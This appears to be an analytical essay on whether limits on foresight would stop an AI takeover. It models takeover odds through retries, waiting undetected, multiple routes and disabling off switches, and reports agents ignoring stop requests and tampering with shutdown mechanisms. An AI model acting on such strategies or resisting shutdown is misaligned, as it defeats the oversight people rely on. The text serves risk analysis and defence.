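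Suppose 100 captains try a plan that has a 5% chance of success. About five will win, and historians may credit their boldness, even though the other 95 were just as bold. Historians would have to compare the winners with the losers to find out whether boldness helped, but many of the losers left few records. The same bias may exaggerate the value of improvisation, because a plan that goes smoothly makes a dull story and people may remember narrow escapes better.

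The conquests still show that a small force can sometimes take over a much larger society without foreseeing most of what will happen, though they can't show how likely such an attempt is to succeed.

### AI as planner and player

Armed forces already use AI in their headquarters. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that NATO declared its Maven Smart System fully operational in August 2026. People disagree about how much of the work of command AI could take over.

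In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue that AI makes human judgement more important in war. Prediction is of little use without good data and clear judgement, so both become more valuable as prediction gets easier. An AI might estimate an 80% chance that a truck is carrying soldiers, but someone still has to decide whether to risk killing civilians. Data in war are often poor, and the enemy has a strong incentive to corrupt them.

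The argument is convincing for an AI that serves a human commander. An AI attempting a takeover wouldn't need people to supply its aims, but it would still need good data.

Recent experiments suggest that AI is already very good at producing plans quickly. In a US Air Force test in 2025, machines generated 30 times more options than human teams, with about the same accuracy, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. In DASH-3, an experiment later that year, American, Canadian and British personnel and several AI tools worked on the same kinds of problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. The humans took about 19 minutes per plan. Evaluators judged 48% of their plans viable, compared with 97% of the best AI tool's plans.

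The conditions of the comparison favoured the machines. In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the experiment's director told Breaking Defense that the problems were deliberately outside the humans' normal training, and that the company behind the best tool had carefully reformatted the briefing material for it. The experiment also left out much of the friction of war. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff announced events such as a closed airfield. A side with a viable plan can also still lose if the enemy reacts well.

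In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models handle missing or false information. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, and three AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 1 using a fixed checklist. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. When false reports replaced 40% of the information, it scored 0.48. Models often used one of two conflicting reports and ignored the other, or resorted to counting troops.

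Some of that decline was unavoidable, since no planner can choose the right target if the relevant sentence is missing. No human officers took the test, so it doesn't show whether people would have coped better. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the judges.

Opponents add another difficulty. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each player forecast the other's next move, then both chose their moves at the same time. Moves ranged from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). In games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were wrong by only 85 points on average and GPT-5.2's by 97.

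GPT-5.2 played cautiously in those games and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it played much more aggressively and won six of eight. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12, took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness, and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Payne also added friction by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more aggressive one, without telling the opponent that it was an accident. These accidents happened in 86% of games.

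Such results depend heavily on the design of the game. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a similar crisis and found that AI players avoided war until one side received an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, after which they used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could make any move instead of choosing from a list, so the study can't show why its results differed from those of Payne's games. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that AI players could capture how strange real people are, even if they imitated human decisions well.

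Few published experiments have had AI fight people directly. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), human teams played 90 rounds of a combat game against each of three types of AI team. The best type, which used a language model to plan and a separately trained network to carry out the plan, won 25.6% of its rounds. These were small research systems, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models.

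A better test is under way. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a US Marine Corps contest in which military personnel and defence contractors play against an AI designed to anticipate its opponents and adapt to them. The games involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups, and run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027.

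## If the limits bind everyone, does the AI keep its advantage?

Watts held that an army doesn't need to eliminate friction, only to suffer less of it than its enemy. People who take AI takeover seriously similarly argue that an AI trying to take over would have to beat humans, not overcome the physical limits on foresight. Its success would depend on how much better it did than they did. A limit on everyone's foresight might leave that advantage as large as before, or reduce it to almost nothing.

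### How much is left to discover?

The critics' argument holds only if people have already found nearly all the regularity in the world. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that to prove this, critics would have to rule out every way of avoiding or altering a chaotic system, because an AI that met an unpredictable obstacle could look for a way around it.

This is a fair answer to someone who thinks takeover is impossible. It is less useful for estimating how likely takeover is, because not knowing how much regularity remains is no reason to expect a lot of it. Humanity's progress is a better guide. In 1950 nobody could usefully forecast the weather by computer, and now forecasts reach about ten days ahead. If people will make many more discoveries over the next fifty years, an AI that made them in five would have a large advantage for a while, even if both sides eventually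 reached the same limit.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, expects something much faster. MIRI's *The Problem* describes, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans, fitting about 200 years of thought into a week. MIRI concedes that they couldn't develop technology 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time. If a tenth of all research time goes to experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinking would make research only ten times faster. But that would still mean a decade of progress every year, and MIRI expects fast thinkers to find ways to get by with fewer experiments.

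In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, the researcher Kaj Sotala responds to the argument that predicting further ahead takes exponentially more measurements and reasoning, so extra intelligence soon stops being worth much. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but thinks humans may not be close to them. The width of the birth canal, the energy that neurons use and the speed of their signals all restrict the human brain, and it would be a coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out at the level those constraints allow. Sotala does expect sharply diminishing returns at some level of intelligence, but admits that nobody knows whether it is near the human level.

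According to research that Sotala cites, people can mentally simulate only about three causes through about six steps, while computer models can include tens of thousands of variables. But more variables don't guarantee a better forecast. Sotala gives the example of a professor who predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The professor's main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised. In the Fragile Families Challenge, models that could draw on thousands of variables did little better than one with four. Considering more causes would help an AI mainly when people had overlooked an important one, such as the Polish government's caution.

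MIRI argues from experience that AI won't stop at the human level. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human. MIRI adds that AI far surpasses people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Some readers thought this was exaggerated. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one participant proposed the softer claim that people usually lose the ability to compete within a handful of years after AI becomes competitive with professionals. Forecasting world events will be a good test, since AI has only recently matched the best human forecasters.

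### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to the chess engine Stockfish in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that predicting Stockfish's moves would take a player at least as good as Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. They expect a superintelligence to succeed just as predictably, even though its actions would be hard to foresee.

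Stockfish also wins without complete foresight. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even Stockfish doesn't compute most of what follows from the rules of chess. MIRI points out that it changes its plans at once when an opponent obstructs them. MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day look further ahead than people.

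But chess lacks the features the critics consider important. It has no dice or hidden pieces, and both players start with equal forces. In rock paper scissors, a superintelligence might be as hard to predict as Stockfish, but it would have no advantage over someone who chose at random. And a chess engine with only its king left can't win, however well it plays. People can be sure Stockfish will beat them because it has beaten so many others, but no AI has a record of takeovers. A few simple models show what happens to a skilled player's advantage when measurements are imperfect, luck affects the result or the sides start unequal.

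### What a thousandfold gain in precision buys

Suppose an AI and a human understand a chaotic system equally well, but the AI measures its starting state a thousand times more precisely. In Heninger's pinball example, each bounce multiplies the error by five, so the AI can predict further by

ln(1000) / ln(5) ≈ 4.3 bounces

If the human can predict three bounces, the AI can predict about seven.

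This advantage is additive, so it stays the same if both sides improve their precision by the same factor. If each measures ten times more precisely than before, both can predict further, but the AI's predictions still reach about four bounces further than the other side's. Chaos of this kind therefore makes the AI's lead hard to widen, but doesn't eliminate it.

The value of a four-bounce lead depends on how far ahead the player needs to see. The lead helps if the best shot depends on the fifth bounce, which only the AI can usefully forecast, but not if it depends on the twentieth, which neither side can. The lead is about seven Lyapunov times, which could be seven seconds in one system and seven months in another.

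The calculation assumes that small errors grow at the same rate however small they are. In turbulent air, the smallest errors grow fastest, so the gap does close. Suppose one forecaster can follow the five largest sizes of eddy, each half as wide as the one before, and a rival with measurements 32 times finer can follow ten. By the earlier sum for eddies, the first forecaster can predict 90% as far ahead as is possible, and the rival 99%. If the limit is two weeks, the rival can forecast a little over a day further ahead, and any more improvement would add at most a few hours.

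The calculation also assumes that the two sides differ only in their measurements. If the human has the rules of the system wrong, an AI that has them right could gain far more than four bounces.

### When luck hides skill

An advantage in foresight also has to affect the result. Suppose that each side's result is its skill plus its luck, and that the side with the better result wins. The AI is more skilled by an amount d. Luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each side's luck is independent of the other's. The difference between their luck then has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the AI wins with probability

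Φ(d / (σ√2))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the skill gap d is 1, the chances are:

| Size of luck (σ) | Chance that the more skilled side wins |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 56% |

The chance falls towards one half as luck matters more, but never below it. Luck alone can't make the weaker side the favourite.

This model supports much of the critics' case. If an unpredictable world makes luck matter a lot and also keeps the skill gap small, a far more intelligent AI could have little better than even odds of winning a single confrontation. The gap would shrink further if humans had AIs of their own. When σ is 1, halving the gap cuts the stronger side's chance of winning from 76% to 64%.

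However, it is a strong assumption that the two sides' luck is independent. Unpredictable events help the weaker side only if they affect the two sides differently, so a storm that delays both armies equally doesn't help it. Suppose σ is 2, but 80% of the variance in each side's result comes from events that affect both sides equally. These events cancel out, and the stronger side's chance of winning rises from 64% to 79%.

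The model also represents skill as a single number and gives the sides equal resources. It covers only one contest, while a struggle for power could involve many.

### Small edges over many rounds

To see what many rounds would do, suppose that the AI and humanity each have 10 units of resources. In every round the loser gives one unit to the winner, and they play until one side has nothing. The AI wins each round with a probability of 55%. Mathematicians call this problem the gambler's ruin. If a side wins each round with probability p, starts with k units and there are N units in all, its chance of taking everything is

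(1 − r^k) / (1 − r^N), where r = (1 − p)/p

For the AI, r is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, so its chance of taking everything is 88%. A small advantage in each round becomes a large one over the whole contest, which lasts 76 rounds on average.

An AI would probably start with much less than humanity has. The starting shares make a large difference:

| AI's units against humanity's | AI's chance if equally skilled | AI's chance if it wins 55% of rounds |
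|---|---|---|
| 10 against 10 | 50% | 88% |
| 5 against 15 | 25% | 65% |
| 2 against 18 | 10% | 34% |

When the AI starts with 2 units against its opponent's 18, its skill more than triples its chance of winning, but it still usually loses. It has a 20% chance of losing the first two rounds, which would eliminate it before its skill could have much effect.

A weak player can partly overcome this by risking less at a time, which lets it survive a longer run of bad luck. An AI that starts with 2 units against 18 has a 55% chance of taking everything if each round is for half a unit, and an 80% chance if each round is for a quarter of a unit.

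The model assumes that the AI's edge never changes, that humans don't learn from their losses and that nobody can switch the AI off. These assumptions favour the AI, and they become less realistic when the stakes are smaller, because the contest takes more rounds and humans have more chances to notice a pattern. The model also assumes, to the AI's disadvantage, that it can gain resources only by winning them from an opponent who is fighting back. A company may instead give its AI more computers and responsibilities because the AI is useful.

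### Poker

In poker, better players keep a steady advantage even though the game is full of luck. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, group poker with warfare because both are highly uncertain but regular enough that the best moves reliably improve the chances of success.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested their program Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million. It played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five of them at a time. Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, where a big blind is a fixed bet one player must make before seeing any cards. Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high win rate. The standard error was 0.025, so the measurement wasn't precise, but Pluribus also won a separate test in which one professional at a time played against five copies of it.

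The standard error implies that, if the hands were independent, luck typically moved a single hand's result by about 2.5 big blinds, some fifty times the average win. A player with this edge would be ahead about 58% of the time after 100 hands and about 97% of the time after 10,000. These figures understate the luck in ordinary poker, because Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method to remove some of it from their results.

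Pluribus won without predicting its opponents in detail. It didn't adapt to their habits, and it usually looked only part of the way through a hand. Beyond that point, it assumed that each player might choose any of four general styles of play, such as folding more or raising more. It also worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets would reveal little about its cards. A sound strategy only draws on average in rock paper scissors, but in poker it profits from opponents' mistakes without having to predict them.

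Pluribus learned this strategy by playing against copies of itself for eight days, which Brown and Sandholm estimated would cost about $144 in rented computing. An AI planning a takeover couldn't practise in the same way without an accurate simulator of politics. It also might not get another try if it failed, whereas poker players can play another hand after losing one.

An AI's superiority in a game doesn't always last. Brown and Sandholm note that AIs beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but people learned to beat them with more practice. They suggest that the methods behind those AIs didn't guarantee a strategy without weaknesses. Such a strategy exists in two-player poker, but there is no such guarantee with six players, where Pluribus simply played well in practice. A struggle for power would have many more players, who could also form alliances.

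The techniques behind Pluribus found uses outside poker. According to Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table*, two companies that Sandholm founded licensed his laboratory's methods, one for uses including business and medicine, the other for defence and intelligence.

### Ten steps that all have to work

The critics' strongest argument is that an AI could be better than any human at every step of a long plan and still probably fail. The chances multiply, as in the boxed AI's chain of events, so a plan of ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success works only about 35% of the time.

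An early failure could also warn the defenders. People who caught an AI copying itself to an outside computer might shut it down, check its other work and watch its successors more closely. If it got another chance, it would then be less likely to succeed. Humans would also start with nearly all the money, weapons and legal authority, and could use AIs of their own to look for signs of a plot.

People might also have time to learn. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a long period with less advanced AI in the world would improve people's chances of controlling a slow-moving attempt to seize power.

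The 35% figure depends on the steps being independent. An AI that can secretly copy itself is probably also good at covering its tracks, so success at one step makes success at the next more likely. If an AI were either good enough for every step or for none, a ten-step plan would have the same 90% chance of success as a single step.

### Other routes and second tries

The main reply to the ten-step argument is that an AI wouldn't depend on a single plan. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes a conjunctive model as one in which a disaster needs several things to happen together, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. In a disjunctive model, any one of several things is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely of them.

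Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argues that AI risk is disjunctive, so blocking one route isn't enough. The series describes four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage. For example, an AI might find a way to make itself far more powerful, or businesses might gradually hand over control because AI does the work better. The routes can combine, since an AI that has gained influence slowly is better placed to make a sudden leap. In the book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala adds that some dangerous abilities could appear well before superintelligence.

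An AI attempting a takeover could have several routes to success, even if each route had many steps. If it tried three independent ten-step plans, each with a 35% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 72%. MIRI expects a superintelligence to prepare many attempts at once if it needs to, and notes that only one has to succeed.

But the routes would probably not be independent. Three plans that use the same hidden channel all fail if somebody finds it, and running several plots at once gives people more to find. Correlation makes a long chain of steps more likely to succeed but a set of alternatives less useful. Assuming independence could therefore lead someone to badly underestimate the chance that ten steps all succeed, or badly overestimate the chance that at least one of ten routes does.

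Second tries can help even more than extra routes. If the AI can quietly repeat any step that fails, and the second try also has a 90% chance, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan 90% of the time. For this to work, nobody can notice the first failure. Suppose instead that the AI has to start the whole plan again after each failure, and that it can do so indefinitely until it succeeds or somebody exposes it. Its chance of eventual success is then

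s / (s + (1 − s)e)

where s is the chance that one attempt works and e is the chance that a failed attempt exposes the AI. With s at 35%, the AI succeeds 84% of the time if one failure in ten exposes it, 52% of the time if half do, and only 35% of the time if all of them do. Defenders therefore don't have to predict the AI's plan to reduce its chances. They can also do so by making sure that failed attempts come to light.

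### Waiting, and choosing the ground

An AI could avoid many of these risks by doing nothing suspicious until it was stronger. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. In the gambler's ruin model, an AI that grew from 2 units to 5 before the contest began would raise its chance of winning from 34% to 65%.

Waiting is also risky. If its developers have a 10% chance each year of exposing or replacing the AI, it has a 59% chance of lasting five years. Its overall chance of success after waiting is 59% of 65%, or 38%, only slightly better than trying at once. If the yearly risk is 15%, the overall chance falls to 29%, which is worse than trying at once. Humans would also use those years to improve their own AIs and defences. Waiting helps an AI most if people keep giving it more power and rarely check what it is doing.

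An AI could also choose plans that depend on the more predictable parts of the world. Kahneman and Klein call a field "high-validity" if it has stable relationships between what people can observe and what happens next. They rate validity as fairly high in medicine and firefighting, and close to zero for long-term political forecasts and the prices of individual shares. An AI with a choice would do better to rely on engineering than on a guess about who will win an election in five years.

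Sotala adds that a field's validity depends on the observer. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory of the atmosphere. By 2015 a program could judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could. An AI might therefore find stable patterns in fields where people see only chance, but nobody can know beforehand which ones.

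Defenders can also try to choose the kind of contest. When σ rises from 1 to 5 in the luck model, the weaker side's chance of winning rises from 24% to 44%, so a side that expects to lose a contest of skill should make the result depend more on luck. Humans who were still in control would have little reason to accept such a gamble, since it would give them only a 44% chance of keeping that control. They would do better to keep the AI's resources small and use rules that don't depend on outguessing it, such as requiring several people to approve any major action.

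### When a shared ceiling narrows the gap

A ceiling on performance reduces an AI's advantage only if it is below the level the AI would otherwise reach. Suppose people score 60 on a task and an AI would score 90 without a ceiling. A ceiling of 95 makes no difference, but a ceiling of 65 cuts the AI's lead from 30 points to 5.

Even a severe limit on foresight constrains only plans that need more foresight than it allows. A plan that depends on one general changing sides may be little more than a gamble for any mind, but a plan to earn money and gradually become indispensable requires knowing much less about what any particular person will do.

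Even if nobody can foresee a shock, some may respond to it better than others. Sotala cites Tetlock and Gardner's argument that the consequences of a surprise are often easier to predict than the surprise itself. Superforecasters showed no ability to foresee events like the attacks of 11 September 2001. But once such an attack has happened, they can answer questions such as whether the United States will threaten military action if the Taliban refuse to hand over Osama bin Laden. An AI that could answer such questions in minutes could act while governments were still holding their first meetings.

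A shared limit on foresight therefore helps humans most in a single confrontation that depends heavily on luck, comes while the AI has few resources, and gives it no second chance if it fails. It helps much less in a long series of small contests that the AI can lose unnoticed, because even a slight advantage adds up over many contests.

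## Does unpredictability give an AI reason to seek power?

Calculating whether an AI could win a struggle for power means assuming that it would start one. Poor foresight might give it a reason to. A planner that can't predict what it will need has reason to gather things that are useful whatever happens, much as a general who can't predict where the enemy will attack holds troops in reserve. But the same uncertainty is also a reason to avoid irreversible gambles, including most takeover attempts.

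### The price of keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, while waiting a year leaves both choices open. If people might learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth, waiting has an extra value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. This is a form of option value, the worth of being able to decide later, when more is known. The OECD calls this form "quasi-option value" and lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn more. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) examined how it relates to a similar theory of when companies should invest.

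Suppose one of two routes will yield 10 and the other nothing, and a planner's forecast picks the right one with probability q. Committing now yields 10q on average. Keeping both routes open until the planner knows which is right yields 10, so the planner should give up at most 10(1 − q) to do so. That is 1 if the forecast is right 90% of the time, and 5 if it is no better than a coin toss. If there are ten routes, only one of which yields 10, and the planner has no idea which it is, the limit is 9.

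The option is worthless if the planner never learns anything. If a later forecast will pick the right route with probability r, waiting adds only 10(r − q). *Information and the concept of option value* similarly proves that when the choice is between developing land fully and not at all, option value can't exceed the value of information. Flexibility is therefore worth most when something is hard to predict but easy to observe in time to act on it, such as the result of an election five years away, which will be known the morning after the vote.

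### From flexibility to power

Money, computing power and allies are useful for many plans. An AI that doesn't know whether it will need a laboratory or a change in the law can hold money and decide later. Staying in operation matters even more, because an AI that has stopped running can't pursue either goal.

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would try to survive, improve themselves and acquire resources. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Bostrom's similar claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that some means help with such a wide range of goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

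The thesis doesn't depend on poor foresight, because an AI that could predict everything would still need money for an expensive plan. But it would need only what the plan costs. Suppose instead that an AI knows only that the cost is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150, and has to raise the money before it finds out. To be 95% sure of having enough, it needs 145, although the average cost is 100.

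Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into a theorem. A small decision tree shows the idea:

```
start ──┬── switched off
        │
        └── keep running ──┬── A
                           └── B
```

Suppose an AI can either be switched off or stay on and reach ending A or B, and it cares only about which of these three endings it reaches. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the endings. Being switched off is best in two of them, and A or B is best in the other four. If there were 99 endings besides being switched off, reaching the best one would require staying on in 99% of the possible orders.

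More generally, suppose one group of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that the first offers at least the same possibilities, under different names. Then, of all the ways to assign any given set of values to the states, at least as many favour the first group as the second.

Turner and colleagues define power as the best result an agent can achieve, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each ending has a random value between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off has only one possible ending, so its power is 1/2, while an agent that can choose between endings A and B has a power of 2/3.

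The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and an AI that always chooses optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that the AI cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. An AI that cared only about its next step would gain nothing from having more choices later.

None of this requires the AI to be uncertain. It knows its own goals and the odds of every outcome, and only the people trying to predict its behaviour are in doubt. It keeps running because the outcome it prefers probably requires it, not because it may learn something. The theorem therefore supports Bostrom's claim but does not show that unpredictability makes an AI seek more power. Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness in the world can make the theorem's conditions hard to meet. They also only conjecture that such an AI would accumulate resources at others' expense.

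### What random goals would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires. In a one-off choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. Having a billion dollars would help with many goals, but trying to get it takes time and may fail, so something useful to have may not be worth pursuing.

With three or more actions, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose two actions each guarantee a single outcome and a third leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability. If the values of the outcomes follow a bell curve, the AI will choose each of the first two actions about 36% of the time and the third about 28%. The third action's value is the average of four outcomes' values, so it is less often the highest of the three.

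This bias might discourage an attack on humanity. People could respond in many ways, so a plan to eliminate them may leave more to chance than the alternatives. Gallow makes this point cautiously, and the bias is weak in any case.

Gallow also finds that, in a series of decisions, an AI would be biased towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an AI can take one of five prizes, offered on successive days, and the game ends when it takes one. The prize offered on the first day is its favourite only one time in five, so it waits 80% of the time. But this bias doesn't always favour survival. If an AI gets another decision each time it survives a round of Russian roulette, and refusing to play ends the game, the bias favours playing. Killing everyone might also leave an AI with fewer decisions to make, because other agents create many of those decisions.

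Gallow's third finding is that an AI would often keep its present desires, because a future self with different desires might choose badly by the AI's present standards. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires an AI to keep its desires.

Gallow's argument is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone leads to takeover. It is less reassuring about the AIs people build, because their goals aren't random. For example, an AI trained to make a profit has an obvious use for money.

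### From wanting power to taking over

David Thorstad, another philosopher, challenged the theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad points out that most people want money but few would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AIs would want power so much that they would disempower humanity to get it. Evidence that AIs would avoid shutdown doesn't show this, because an AI could want to keep running so that it could go on helping people.

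Thorstad also objects to counting outcomes. Suppose developers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a place the AI can never leave, where it can choose among 100 harmless activities such as counting sheep. In the small tree above, 100 of the 102 endings would then be in Dreamland, so about 98% of the possible orders would favour going there. If this count predicts what the AI would do, developers have an easy way to make AIs harmless. But if a clever AI would see all those activities as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

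The counting method's result depends on how someone divides the world into states. This problem remains even if, as one might reply, staying active would still offer more options because the AI could often enter Dreamland later.

Thorstad's objection about training seems the most serious. Thorstad wouldn't rob an old lady crossing the street, no matter how many other crimes he could commit. Similarly, training doesn't assign an AI's values at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good goals, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also acknowledge that trained systems rarely choose optimally.

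Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and cites its refusal as evidence that modern AIs understand human values. But a sensible answer in conversation is weak evidence of what an AI would do if it had a task to finish and the means to carry out such a plan.

### When flexibility means holding back

An AI could lose everything in a failed takeover attempt, so option value can also favour restraint. Suppose success is worth 10 to an AI, failure is worth 0, and continued cooperation with people is worth 6. An attempt with a 70% chance of success is worth 7, which is better than cooperating forever. But if the AI could wait until it knew whether an attempt would work, it would get 10 in 70% of cases and could go on cooperating in the rest, for an average of 8.8. It should therefore wait if it would lose less than 1.8 by doing so. With a 90%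 chance of success, that threshold would fall to 0.6.

An AI that waits will still attack whenever it learns that it would win, and it may not be able to wait for long if its developers plan to replace it. A bargain could do more to prevent an attack. If people raised the value of cooperation from 6 to 8, an attempt with a 70% chance of success would no longer be worthwhile, even for an AI that couldn't wait. Each side would have to believe that the other would keep the bargain.

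Good relations also give an AI options. An AI that steals money loses the help of anyone who finds out, which it wouldn't if it earned the money. Poor foresight therefore gives an AI most reason to seek forms of power that don't make enemies, such as savings and a reputation for useful work. Seeking power this way is less alarming than an attack, but it could leave the AI in a much stronger position if it later decided to attack.

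### Letting people decide

An AI can also be unsure what it should try to achieve. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what a human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the game with an example from Russell. An AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Its value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with equal probability, so booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and loses nothing. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

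Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by leaving the decision to them. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This gain is the value of the information in the human's choice, like a planner's gain from waiting to learn which route is right. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. For example, if the hotel's value were between −10 and 90, booking without asking would be worth 40 and asking first would be worth 40.5.

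People make mistakes, however, and an AI can misunderstand them. If Alice's answer has a chance e of being wrong, asking is worth 18 − 26e to the less certain assistant, which should ask unless more than 31% of answers are wrong. Asking is worth 40.5 − 41e to the confident assistant, which should stop asking once the error rate passes about 1.2%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, when the human is imperfectly rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Sometimes the AI is right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

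Neth adds that some AIs might not want to learn more. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading.

The AI also has to be uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an action worth either 2 or −50 to a human. Because of a programming error, the AI thinks the action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are positive, so an order to stop gives the AI no reason to stop. Carey shows that a hard-wired stop command can help, but only if the AI can't avoid situations in which people can use it.

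An AI's reason to seek power also depends on who knows more. Even an AI that is sure of its goals has reason to listen to people who know something important that it doesn't, but it may do better by ignoring them if it knows things they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI can then have reason to disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, an AI that has another source for what people know might also disable the switch first, then learn, and only then decide, which would keep its options open at the human's expense.

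Chaos and the other limits on foresight make an AI uncertain about how to reach its goals, but not about what those goals should be. This uncertainty gives it reason to gather resources, keep running and avoid gambles it can't reverse. It doesn't by itself give the AI reason to accept correction. For that, developers would have to build in uncertainty about its aims. They could also make shutdown less final, since an AI that expects them to keep a copy and run it again loses fewer options when they switch it off.

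### Do today's AI agents resist shutdown?

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of AI agents doing software work. They tested seven models in 63,000 trials with six kinds of request, such as a direct order or a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (the amount of text it was allowed to process). The agents could check whether a request was genuine using a digital signature.

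Most complied. They failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a second set and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the second set. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any set.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the programming tasks without the signature check, so the agents couldn't tell who was asking. On the second set, Qwen's rate rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's from zero to 23%. Not every model changed this way, and the two sets of trials differed in other details, such as the number of points tested in each task. But the result fits Neth's argument that an AI has less reason to defer when it doubts the signal.

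Some of this resistance was useful. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none.

The agents' stated reasons had little to do with gaining power. Some doubted that the request was genuine, and others wanted to finish the task. After one warning about its token use, the model Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before it used up the budget. These may not have been the real reasons, and many agents kept working without giving any. Some continued even after confirming that the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schlatter and others in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a task.

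An agent that persuaded people never to ask it to stop would get a perfect score in *ShutdownMod*. The study also didn't measure whether agents acquire resources, and it varied uncertainty about who had sent a message, not about the future. A closer test of the option-value argument would give agents a choice between two routes and vary how reliable their forecasts were. Researchers could then see whether agents with worse forecasts took more money or computer access than the task required, and whether they became more or less willing to let someone switch them off.
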